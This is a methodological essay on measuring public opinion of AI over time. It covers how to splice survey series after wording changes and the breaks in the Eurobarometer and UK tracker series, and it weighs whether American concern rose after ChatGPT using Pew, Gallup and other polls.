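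Gnambs and colleagues used 30 interviews to check that people understood the questions, then tested the questions' structure and precision in a web survey of 1,084 people. These are sensible tests for a new instrument, but neither can show that the scenarios will keep their meaning over the years. *Attitudes, experiences, and usage intentions of artificial intelligence* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a random sample of 1,098 German adults on similar topics, which provides some material for an early baseline.

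Scenario questions alone would miss general unease about AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, people rated AI in general worse than nearly every specific type of AI it listed. A panel that asked only about X-rays and school software could find stable attitudes while general worry grew, so it makes sense to keep at least one question about "AI" alongside the scenarios.

### Joining the old series to the new one

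A *splice* joins a series asked in an old wording to one asked in a new wording. It needs at least one wave in which random parts of the sample get each version. Suppose a pollster rewords her question about worry in wave 2:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | 38% | 46% |
| New wording | Not asked | 50% |
| New wording, spliced | 42% | 50% |

In wave 2, the new wording produced 4 points more worry than the old one among otherwise similar people. Adding those 4 points to wave 1's 38% gives 42%, so the adjusted rise to wave 2's 50% is 8 points, compared with 12 points unadjusted.

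The old wording alone also shows a rise of 8 points, from 38% to 46%, and this is no coincidence:

50 − [38 + (50 − 46)] = 46 − 38 = 8

The 50% appears twice and cancels out, so the people who got the new wording add nothing to the estimate of change between these two waves. The estimate is simply the difference between 38% and 46%, and with 1,000 people per group, its margin of error is about 4.3 points. Treating the 12-point rise and the 4-point wording effect as independent estimates would give a margin of about 6.1 points, which is too wide because both depend on the same 50%.

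A splice becomes useful in wave 3, when the pollster can drop the old wording. Suppose 55% of respondents then report worry under the new wording. Worry has risen 5 points since wave 2, measured directly, and 13 points since wave 1, measured through the splice. The 13-point figure depends on four groups of respondents, so its margin of error is about 6.1 points, compared with about 4.3 if the pollster had kept the old wording throughout.

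She can reduce this added uncertainty with a larger overlap. With 4,000 people per wording in wave 2 instead of 1,000, the margin on the change from wave 1 to wave 3 falls to about 4.8 points. Each further change of wording widens the margin again. With 1,000 people per wording, a second splice would raise it from 6.1 to about 7.5 points, which is a good reason not to reword a question every few years.

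Adding 4 points is also only one way to adjust the earlier figure. The new wording raised worry from 46% to 50%, a factor of 1.087, and multiplying 38% by that factor gives 41.3% instead of 42%. The difference is trivial here, but it can matter for rare answers. If a new wording lowered an answer by 5 points, subtracting 5 points from an earlier figure of 3% would give −2%, which is impossible.

A national adjustment can also distort the trend within groups. In the 2009 experiment by Schuldt and colleagues, belief was 6.3 points higher overall when the question said "climate change" instead of "global warming", but 16.2 points higher among Republicans and 0.5 points lower among Democrats. A pollster who switched to "climate change" and added 6.3 points to everyone's earlier results would have reported a false rise of about 10 points among Republicans and a false fall of about 7 among Democrats.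 Each group needs its own adjustment, so the overlap sample must be large enough to estimate one for each group.

### When the wording effect changes

The splice applies the wording effect measured in wave 2 to wave 1, where nobody measured it. The table shows how the result changes if the true effect in wave 1 was different.

| True wording effect in wave 1 | What the new wording would have given in wave 1 | True change on the new wording | Change according to the splice |
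|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 38% | 12 points | 8 points |
| 4 points | 42% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 8 points | 46% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 12 points | 50% | None | 8 points |

The splice gives 8 points every time, because it can only reproduce the change on the old wording. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of that change without making the splice more valid.

This is a serious problem for a tracker of attitudes toward AI. A pollster usually rewords the question because the old term has taken on a new meaning, and that shift in meaning also tends to change the gap between the two wordings. In the made-up public from earlier, worry about "AI" rose from 20% in 2021 to 40% in 2026 because half the people had switched from voice assistants to chatbots. Suppose 60% would say in 2026 that they were worried if asked about "chatbots" instead. A pollster who switched to that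 word that year would find a wording effect of 20 points. Splicing would add those 20 points to the 2021 figure, giving 40% worried about chatbots in 2021, before those chatbots existed.

The spliced series rises from 40% to 60%, the same 20 points as the series that asked about "AI". If the old question mixed a change in attitude with a change in what "AI" referred to, the spliced series still mixes them. That may not matter to the minister, but the psychologist gains only a clearer question for the future.

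Asking both wordings in several waves gives some evidence of whether the gap between their results is stable. If the gap is close to 4 points in three successive waves, it was probably close to 4 points in the wave before them. This inference is less reliable for earlier waves, and least reliable across an event like the release of ChatGPT. If the gap grows from wave to wave, the analyst should publish the two series separately.

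A pollster can also keep the old wording permanently for part of the sample. With 2,000 people per wave, she might give the new wording to 1,500 and the old one to 500. For results near 50%, the margin of error on a change between two waves would be about 3.6 points for the new wording, compared with 3.1 if everybody got it. It would be 6.2 points for the old wording, which is too wide to detect small changes but narrow enough to detect a large divergence between the two wordings.

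### "Biotechnology" and "genetic engineering"

The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey program, used two terms from the start of its series on biotechnology. In questions 35 to 47 of the spring 1991 survey, interviewers said "biotechnology" to half the respondents and "genetic engineering" to the other half, according to *Eurobarometer 35.1*, the survey's record at the American data archive ICPSR. The data file shows which term each person heard, so analysts can still treat the two wordings as separate series.

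Marlier (1994), in *Biotechnology and genetic engineering*, reports that in the next survey, in 1993, "genetic engineering" was again less familiar and had more negative connotations where the two terms differed, as in 1991. Across both terms, 48% expected the technology to improve life over the next 20 years, down from 50%, and 15% expected it to make life worse, up from 11%. Fewer people declined to answer in 1993, but that alone does not explain the worse balance, because the share of optimists among those who took a side fell from 82% to 76%.

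The pooled fall of 2 points understates the fall in optimism about "genetic engineering", which Marlier describes as considerable and largest in Germany. If the two halves of the sample were the same size, the pooled figure is the average of the two terms, so their changes add up to about −4 points. If "genetic engineering" lost 6 points, for example, "biotechnology" must have gained about 2. The gap between the terms stayed the same only if both lost 2 points, but then Marlier would hardly have singled out one of them, so the gap very probably widened within two years.

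The made-up figures below fit the pooled results and show what a splice would have done with such a change.

| | 1991 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Biotechnology" | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| "Genetic engineering" | 44% | 38% | −6 |
| Pooled | 50% | 48% | −2 |

Suppose the Eurobarometer had asked only about "biotechnology" in 1991 and had switched to "genetic engineering" in 1993, with a split ballot that year. The 1993 gap is 20 points, so the splice would put optimism about "genetic engineering" in 1991 at 36%. The spliced series would rise by 2 points, although optimism had actually fallen by 6 points. Asking about both terms from the first wave avoids this error.

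The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* lists seven surveys in the series, from 1991 to 2010, with new subjects such as synthetic biology added to the older ones. Even in a long series, figures from different years need checking before they are compared. CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*, a news item from the EU's research information service, puts optimism about biotechnology at 52% in 2005. The small increase from 50% in 1991 may not reflect a change in attitudes, because the 1991 figure pools two terms and CORDIS mentions only one. The European Community also had 12 members in 1991, while the 2005 survey covered 25 countries.

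### From "robots" to "robots and artificial intelligence"

The first survey in the Eurobarometer's series on robots, in 2012, defined a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction." Its examples included a factory-floor helper, a robot cleaner and a search-and-rescue machine. All three are helpful machines, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

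Even so, the share of respondents with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 (European Commission, 2012) to 64% in 2014, as Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports. More personal experience with robots cannot explain the fall. In 2012, 88% of people with such experience were positive, compared with 68% of those without. Since 70% were positive overall, only about a tenth of respondents can have had any experience. Experience became more common by 2014, which should have raised the positive share.

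The 2017 survey had a wider scope, covering robots and AI, digital technologies in general, people's digital skills, and their trust in stories on social networks, according to Participation Pool's *Eurobarometer “Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life”* (2017). The term had also changed. The statement that GovAI copied for its American wording experiment reads "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." GovAI also cites the survey's finding that 40% of people who usually had trouble paying their bills held negative views of "robots and AI", which suggests that the general question now used the longer phrase too.

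In the best-known analysis of the series, *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel treat it as a series about robots. They quote the general question as asking for people's "view of robots" and do not discuss the addition of AI. They used answers from 80,396 people in 27 countries from 2012, 2014 and 2017. They combined the general question with two others, on whether robots are good for society and whether they are needed for hard or dangerous jobs, into a score from 0 to 9. They also analyzed how comfortable people were with four particular uses. Higher numbers in the table are more favorable.

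| | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view (three questions) | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot performing a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots caring for elderly or infirm people | Not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Traveling in a driverless car | Not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

The general score fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation in five years. Nearly half of that fall came between 2012 and 2014, before AI was added to the questions in 2017, so the new wording cannot explain that part, though it could explain some of the rest. GovAI's experiment found that answers differed little whether the question used "AI", "robots" or both, but it tested only one question, on which nearly everyone agreed, and it ran in another country a year later. The addition may also have meant little to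 many Europeans, since fewer than half said in 2017 that they had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the past year.

Gnambs and Appel tested comparability and report that the general score had approximate measurement invariance across waves and countries, with details in a supplement. This is more than most trackers offer, but the test covers only the three general questions. If all three gained the words "and artificial intelligence" and people judged AI a little more harshly than robots, the answers could have shifted together, and such a test easily misses a shared shift.

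The largest change in the table, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations in comfort with a robot at work, cannot be tested for invariance because it was measured with a single question. Nearly all of the fall came between 2014 and 2017. Comfort with operations and driverless cars rose slightly in the same period, so the fall was not part of a general decline across the survey. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news about robots taking jobs may be responsible. That is plausible, but a sudden drop on one question is also a reason to compare its exact wording in the two waves.

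The table also shows why a pollster should not replace a general question with a specific one and plot the answers as a single trend. In every wave, people were more favorable to robots in general than to any particular use. University of Würzburg's *Increasing Skepticism Against Robots* (2019), a summary of the study, suggests that people grow more critical when a robot becomes specific and personal contact seems close. Switching from the general question to the one about surgery would have looked like a sharp drop in support, even though support for robotic surgery was rising.

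The definition also did not determine what respondents pictured. Gnambs and Appel did not examine this, but they cite research showing that most people imagine a robot as human-like. They count voice assistants such as Alexa among the robots already in use, so the meaning of "robot" was broadening too.

### The British government's tracker

CDEI's *The tide is changing* (2023) says the British tracker's methodology stayed consistent over its first three waves so that readers could compare results from year to year. However, some questions changed. In 2021, one asked about AI's impact on "types of people or organisations", and its 2022 replacement asked about "types of situations". The table lists some later changes from the 2022 to 2024 reports.

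| Subject | Earlier version | Later version | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of data use | The one "greatest risk" (2022) | The "greatest risks" (2023) | Insecure data: 28%, then 57% |
| Areas that AI will affect most | "Biggest changes" (2022) | "Biggest positive impact" (2023) | Healthcare: 38%, then 34% |
| Trust in regulators to use data for society's benefit | No examples (2022) | Examples of regulators (2023) | 51%, then 56% |
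| AI's impact on society | Positive means 8 to 10 (2023) | Positive means 6 to 10 (2024) | Positive: 14%, then 43% |

The share of people who chose insecure data as a risk doubled between 2022 and 2023, but this isn't evidence that fear doubled, because people could choose only one risk in 2022 and several in 2023. The healthcare figures, 38% and then 34%, aren't comparable either, because one survey asked about AI transforming healthcare and the other about AI improving it. Someone can expect AI to transform hospitals without expecting it to improve them.

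DSIT warns that the added examples may have contributed to the rise in trust in regulators. Its other results support this warning, because people had not become more trusting in general. Trust in most other organizations to use data for society's benefit barely moved, and trust in university researchers fell from 66% to 63%. The rise could reflect the examples or a real gain in trust specific to regulators. To separate the two, DSIT could have shown the examples to a random half of the roughly 2,100 people it asked about regulators. The margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about 4.3 points, just narrow enough to detect an effect of 5 points.

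The apparent tripling of optimism about AI came instead from a change in how DSIT grouped the answers. People rated AI's impact from 0 to 10 in both years, but DSIT widened the positive range from 8–10 to 6–10 and the negative range from 0–3 to 0–4. Anyone with the individual answers can regroup the old waves by the new rule and get exact figures, so this break needs no splice, unlike a change of wording. DSIT published the raw data for 2022. The 2024 question also asked about AI's impact on the respondent personally, and regrouping cannot remove any effect of that addition.

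The tracker's record-keeping is better than most. DSIT marks reworded questions with a "b" in its data tables, and the reports list notable edits. But the 2023 report still labels the changed trust question Q14, and the 2024 report explains the new cut-offs in a footnote. A reader who relied on the labels alone would miss both changes.

Another DSIT survey, the Public Engagement Survey, first ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and took over some topics, including digital skills, from an older government survey. DSIT says that readers should not compare the two directly, because both the method and the questions changed. Linking them would have meant running both surveys in full at the same time, which costs far more than giving half a sample an old question. Without an overlap, the results are best shown as separate lines on a chart.

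## Judging whether concern about AI has risen since 2021

More Americans say they are worried about AI than in 2021. Nearly all of the increase in Pew's surveys came in a 14-point jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, which neither sampling error nor a change in the survey can explain. Pew's Alec Tyson called it "a notable shift in public opinion" in TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*. It is unclear whether people changed their minds about AI or began to take "AI" to mean something else.

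### Four explanations of the 2023 jump

The simplest explanation is that people changed their minds, so that software they had found harmless in 2022 worried them in 2023. Another is that ChatGPT changed what people pictured when they heard "AI", and they found the new thing more worrying than the old.

Many people may also have had no real opinion in 2022 and formed one by 2023. Pew's question has no "don't know" option, so someone without a view would probably have chosen "equally concerned and excited". That share fell from 46% to 36%, which fits this explanation. But the share who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 15% to 10%, and people forming a first opinion would not cause that.

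Awareness figures in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* also count against this explanation. Concern rose from 31% to 47% among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot grew by seven points, but in December that group was the less concerned of the two. If the only change had been 7% of adults moving into it from the other group and adopting its views, national concern would have fallen by about half a point.

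The last explanation is events in the news, which can work through any of the others. Alarming headlines can change people's minds, give them a new picture of AI or prompt them to form a first opinion. They can also put people in a bad mood briefly, which would make the jump misleading. But concern should then have fallen in later waves, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three waves since. Steady bad news could have kept the mood going, though after three years such a mood is hard to distinguish from an attitude.

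### Castro's objection

When Pew published the 2023 figures, Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told TechNewsWorld that people usually worry less about a technology as they get used to it. He argued that worry about AI was growing because the meaning of the term kept changing, and that people asked about AI in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". He also blamed negative headlines.

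The timing fits the objection, since the jump came within about eight months of ChatGPT's release.

A change in what people mean by "AI" explains the size of the jump less well. In the earlier calculation with YouGov's ratings, moving a fifth of respondents from robots to customer support chatbots lowered the average net rating by only 3.2 points. Pew's equivalent figure, the excited share minus the concerned share, fell by 19 points, from −23 to −42. Even if every American had switched from robots to support chatbots, YouGov's average would have fallen by only 16 points. A complete switch from robots to text generation tools, the category that includes ChatGPT, would have lowered it by 2 points.

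This comparison is rough because YouGov asked about effects on society and Pew asked about feelings. YouGov also ran its poll in August 2023, so it measured opinions of robots and chatbots after the jump.

A stronger version of Castro's objection is that people may have thought of separate products when they heard "AI" and, after ChatGPT, begun to think of one large force that might take their jobs or escape control. In YouGov's poll, AI in general scored well below the average for the types of AI people had in mind. If everybody made this switch, the average would fall by 14 points, but a complete switch within eight months is unlikely. A person who starts to see AI as a threatening force has also arguably changed her mind about it.

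So a change in what people mean by "AI" probably explains some of the jump in concern, but not most of it. Surveys that told people what to judge are a better test.

### Surveys that name the decision

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and 1,488 others in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner.

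Respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. The examples included Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but no chatbot like ChatGPT. The definition included an instruction to disregard unrealistic systems such as Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films. The table gives the average answers across the seven decisions.

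| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The study's headline result is that the share of people answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. These figures come from the abstract, which rounds the first one down. Some of the rise may come from people who already objected and now chose the stronger answer. Such switching doesn't affect the combined share of the two negative answers, which rose by about 5 points, from 47% to 52%. Very few people answered "don't know" in either wave, so newly formed opinions can explain little of the change, unless people without a view had chosen "neutral".

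A second question supports the result. Baumann and colleagues asked who should make each decision, and the share who wanted a human to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. A shift in how people use the answer scale is less likely to explain this rise, because the options describe different arrangements rather than degrees of approval.

A change in what people mean by "AI" can distort these answers less than it can distort Pew's, because granting a loan on the basis of a credit history was the same decision in both years. But respondents could still picture a different kind of AI making that decision. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the change may partly reflect new ideas of what counts as AI, and that they can't be sure the definition worked.

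Changes to the questionnaire are another reason for caution. The second version dropped two sets of questions about technology and added a question about familiarity with ChatGPT. The study describes this question alongside the digital skills questions, which came before the definition. If it came there too, respondents had ChatGPT in mind just before they judged the seven decisions.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey also suggests that concern has risen. It repeated questions about six named uses of AI, and the share concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in late 2024. Only 18% had heard of this use in 2024, and about as few had in the first survey, so most people were judging the description they had just read. According to the institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the first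 survey took place before ChatGPT was released. The second covered Northern Ireland as well as Great Britain and deliberately included more people with low incomes or few digital skills. Weighting should correct for most of this, but the institute treats its comparisons only as signs of a trend.

A third survey that asked about the same defined technology each time found no such change. In March 2021 and April 2023, Jason Jones and Steven Skiena asked Americans about a computer system that could do any intellectual task a human can. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that people in 2023 were more convinced than those in 2021 that such a system is possible, but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether anyone should build it. Both were weakly in favor. With almost 500 people in each group, the survey would probably have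 detected a shift as large as Pew's but could have missed one of 5 points. The researchers also recruited the second group through Prolific because Google had closed the survey service they used for the first. Differences between the two groups could therefore have hidden a change in opinion.

These studies make it likely that people did change their minds. The Swiss and British questions left much less room than Pew's for the meaning of "AI" to shift, and the answers still became more negative. The studies can't show how much of Pew's 14-point increase came from people changing their minds, because they come from other countries and ask about acceptance or concern over particular uses. Comparing the Swiss 5 points with the American 14 therefore doesn't show that about a third of the American increase was real.

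### Other American series

No other American series in regular use covers the jump. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) describes two series that Jones ran, one that stopped just before the jump and one that started after it. The first was a weekly survey from 2020 to 2022 that asked, "How much do you oppose or support the development of Artificial Intelligence?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average never fell below the midpoint in 82 weeks, and in April 2022 it was 4.48, about half a point above it.

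Since April 18, 2024, a daily survey has asked 11 Prolific users how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". The average over the first 30 days was 0.99 on a scale from −3 to +3. This average isn't comparable with the weekly series, which asks people to rate their support, because asking people whether they agree with a supportive statement tends to draw more favorable answers. Comparing the two directly would suggest that support doubled while Pew's respondents were growing more worried. The two series also can't be joined, because they don't overlap.

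Within the daily series, the average had fallen to 0.46 by May 2026. Jones gives a margin of about 0.05 for each 30-day average, which looks too narrow for about 330 people. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1.8, the margin is closer to 0.2 for each average and 0.27 for the difference, but the fall of 0.53 is still larger than chance would explain. In a model with one turning point, support rose until April 18, 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by about one scale point a year.

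The daily survey also invites people to explain their answer in one to three sentences. About 70% do, and Jones publishes the text. Mentions of water or electricity have become much more common, so some respondents are now thinking of data centers. An analyst could code these explanations for mentions of chatbots, robots or image generators, and see whether support fell among people who wrote about the same thing throughout.

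Polls by Gallup, Quinnipiac University and the research organization NORC have shorter trends, all of which begin after ChatGPT's release. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) reads out a definition of AI that mentions text, images and decisions, and later asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asks whether AI will make society better, make it worse or not make much difference "over the next 20 years". The table compares the latest changes.

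| Series | Negative answer | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| NORC | AI will make society worse | 51% (August 2025) | 54% (November 2025) | +3 |

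All four became more negative, but the changes in Pew's and NORC's figures are small enough to be sampling error. NORC surveyed about 1,100 people each time, so the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 points before accounting for weighting. NORC sensibly describes opinion as stable.

Part of the change in Quinnipiac's poll comes from more people giving an opinion, as the share who gave no answer fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who chose a side, "more harm" rose from 54% to 62%, an increase of about 8 points, compared with 11 among all respondents.

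The trend in Gallup's figures depends on the starting year. Opinion turned sharply against AI between 2025 and 2026, but this only returned it to its 2023 level. Pew's series has no similar temporary fall in negative views. The two questions measure different things, since a person can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited about it.

### Expected job losses

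Questions about a concrete outcome leave less to interpretation than questions about feelings. Pew asked in August 2024 and June 2026 whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Park reports that the share expecting fewer rose from 64% to 71%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points on the difference. Gallup's poll, which asks about the next ten years, also found a rise over the past year, from 73% to 79%. In Quinnipiac University's poll, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

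Three pollsters asking different questions therefore found that more Americans now expect AI to reduce employment. The word "jobs" has kept its meaning, but a respondent who used to picture factory robots when asked about AI may now picture chatbots doing office work. That change matters less for this topic, because the respondent expects fewer jobs than before, whichever machine they have in mind. The psychologist might still object that the respondent's opinion of factory robots never changed.

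People may also expect heavy job losses without worrying about them, for example if they are retired. Quinnipiac University comes closer to measuring worry by asking employed people how concerned they are that AI may make their own job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Most respondents presumably know what their own job involves, so at least that part of the question is clear.

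These trends all began after early 2023, so they can't settle what happened then. They are better evidence that worry has grown since 2025.

### Agreement between surveys in one year

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026 by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used random samples or randomly recruited panels. The questions differ a good deal, but in each survey more people answered negatively than positively.

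The answer options affected the size of the gap between negative and positive answers. Quinnipiac University let people choose only between more good and more harm, and 34% chose good and 55% harm. Gallup also let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, which 52% chose, leaving 9% for good and 39% for harm. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's poll, by more than four to one in Gallup's and by nearly six to one in Pew's. The polls support describing American opinion in 2026 as more negative than positive, but they don't support any single ratio.

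A simple model shows why this agreement supports a claim about one year better than a claim about change. Suppose the average answer to question *k* in year *t* is roughly:

*y_kt* = *a_t* + *m_t* + *w_k*

Here *a* is the attitude toward a fixed idea of AI, *m* is the effect of what people currently mean by "AI", and *w* is the effect of the question's wording. Five questions asked in the same year have different values of *w*. If all five give a negative result, the wording is unlikely to be the reason, and *a* + *m* is probably negative.

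Comparing answers to the same question in 2021 and 2026 removes *w*, as long as the wording has the same effect in both years, and leaves the change in *a* plus the change in *m*. Adding more questions doesn't separate those two changes, because the questions all use the word "AI" and share the same *m*. Even if five trends rose together, a change in what people take "AI" to mean could explain all of them.

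Roser's comparison also has only one series that starts in 2021. About twice as many Americans in Pew's survey were concerned as excited that year, but, as Roser notes, Pew worded the question differently then. The other four surveys show that Americans are negative about AI now, but not whether they were less negative in 2021.

### What the flat line since 2023 conceals

The breakdown by age in Park shows that opinion had not settled, even though Pew's figure for concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023.

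| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% | 0 |

Young adults became much more worried while people aged 50 to 64 became much less so, and the two changes nearly cancel out. Each age group has a larger margin of error than the whole sample, but the older group's figure fell in every wave, which is unlikely to be chance. In Gallup's poll, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good also rose sharply, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and Jones found that support fell faster among younger respondents.

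Coarse answer options can also hide change. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times, and about half of Pew's respondents were already giving that answer. This may be one reason Pew's figure hardly moved in the past year while Gallup's and Quinnipiac's rose.

Measured concern can also stay flat when both people's attitudes and what they mean by "AI" have changed. If people became less worried about the chatbots of 2023 but began to associate "AI" with more capable systems that worried them more, the result could still be 52%. Pew's figures can't rule this out. Pew also removed its definition of AI before the 2026 wave, which may have offset a real change in concern.

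The gap between the parties has also reversed. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, the figures were 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In 2026 they were 49% and 56%, so the gap had shifted by about 22 points in three years without changing the national total.

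Jones found a similar reversal with a different question. Republican support for developing AI has exceeded Democratic support since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may favor a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge. If so, Democrats and Republicans may now differ in what they mean by "AI" as well as in how they feel about it, much as Cohen's students read different values into the same welfare proposal. An analyst with Pew's February 2026 data could start by checking whether Democrats and Republicans named different types of AI when asked what first came to mind.
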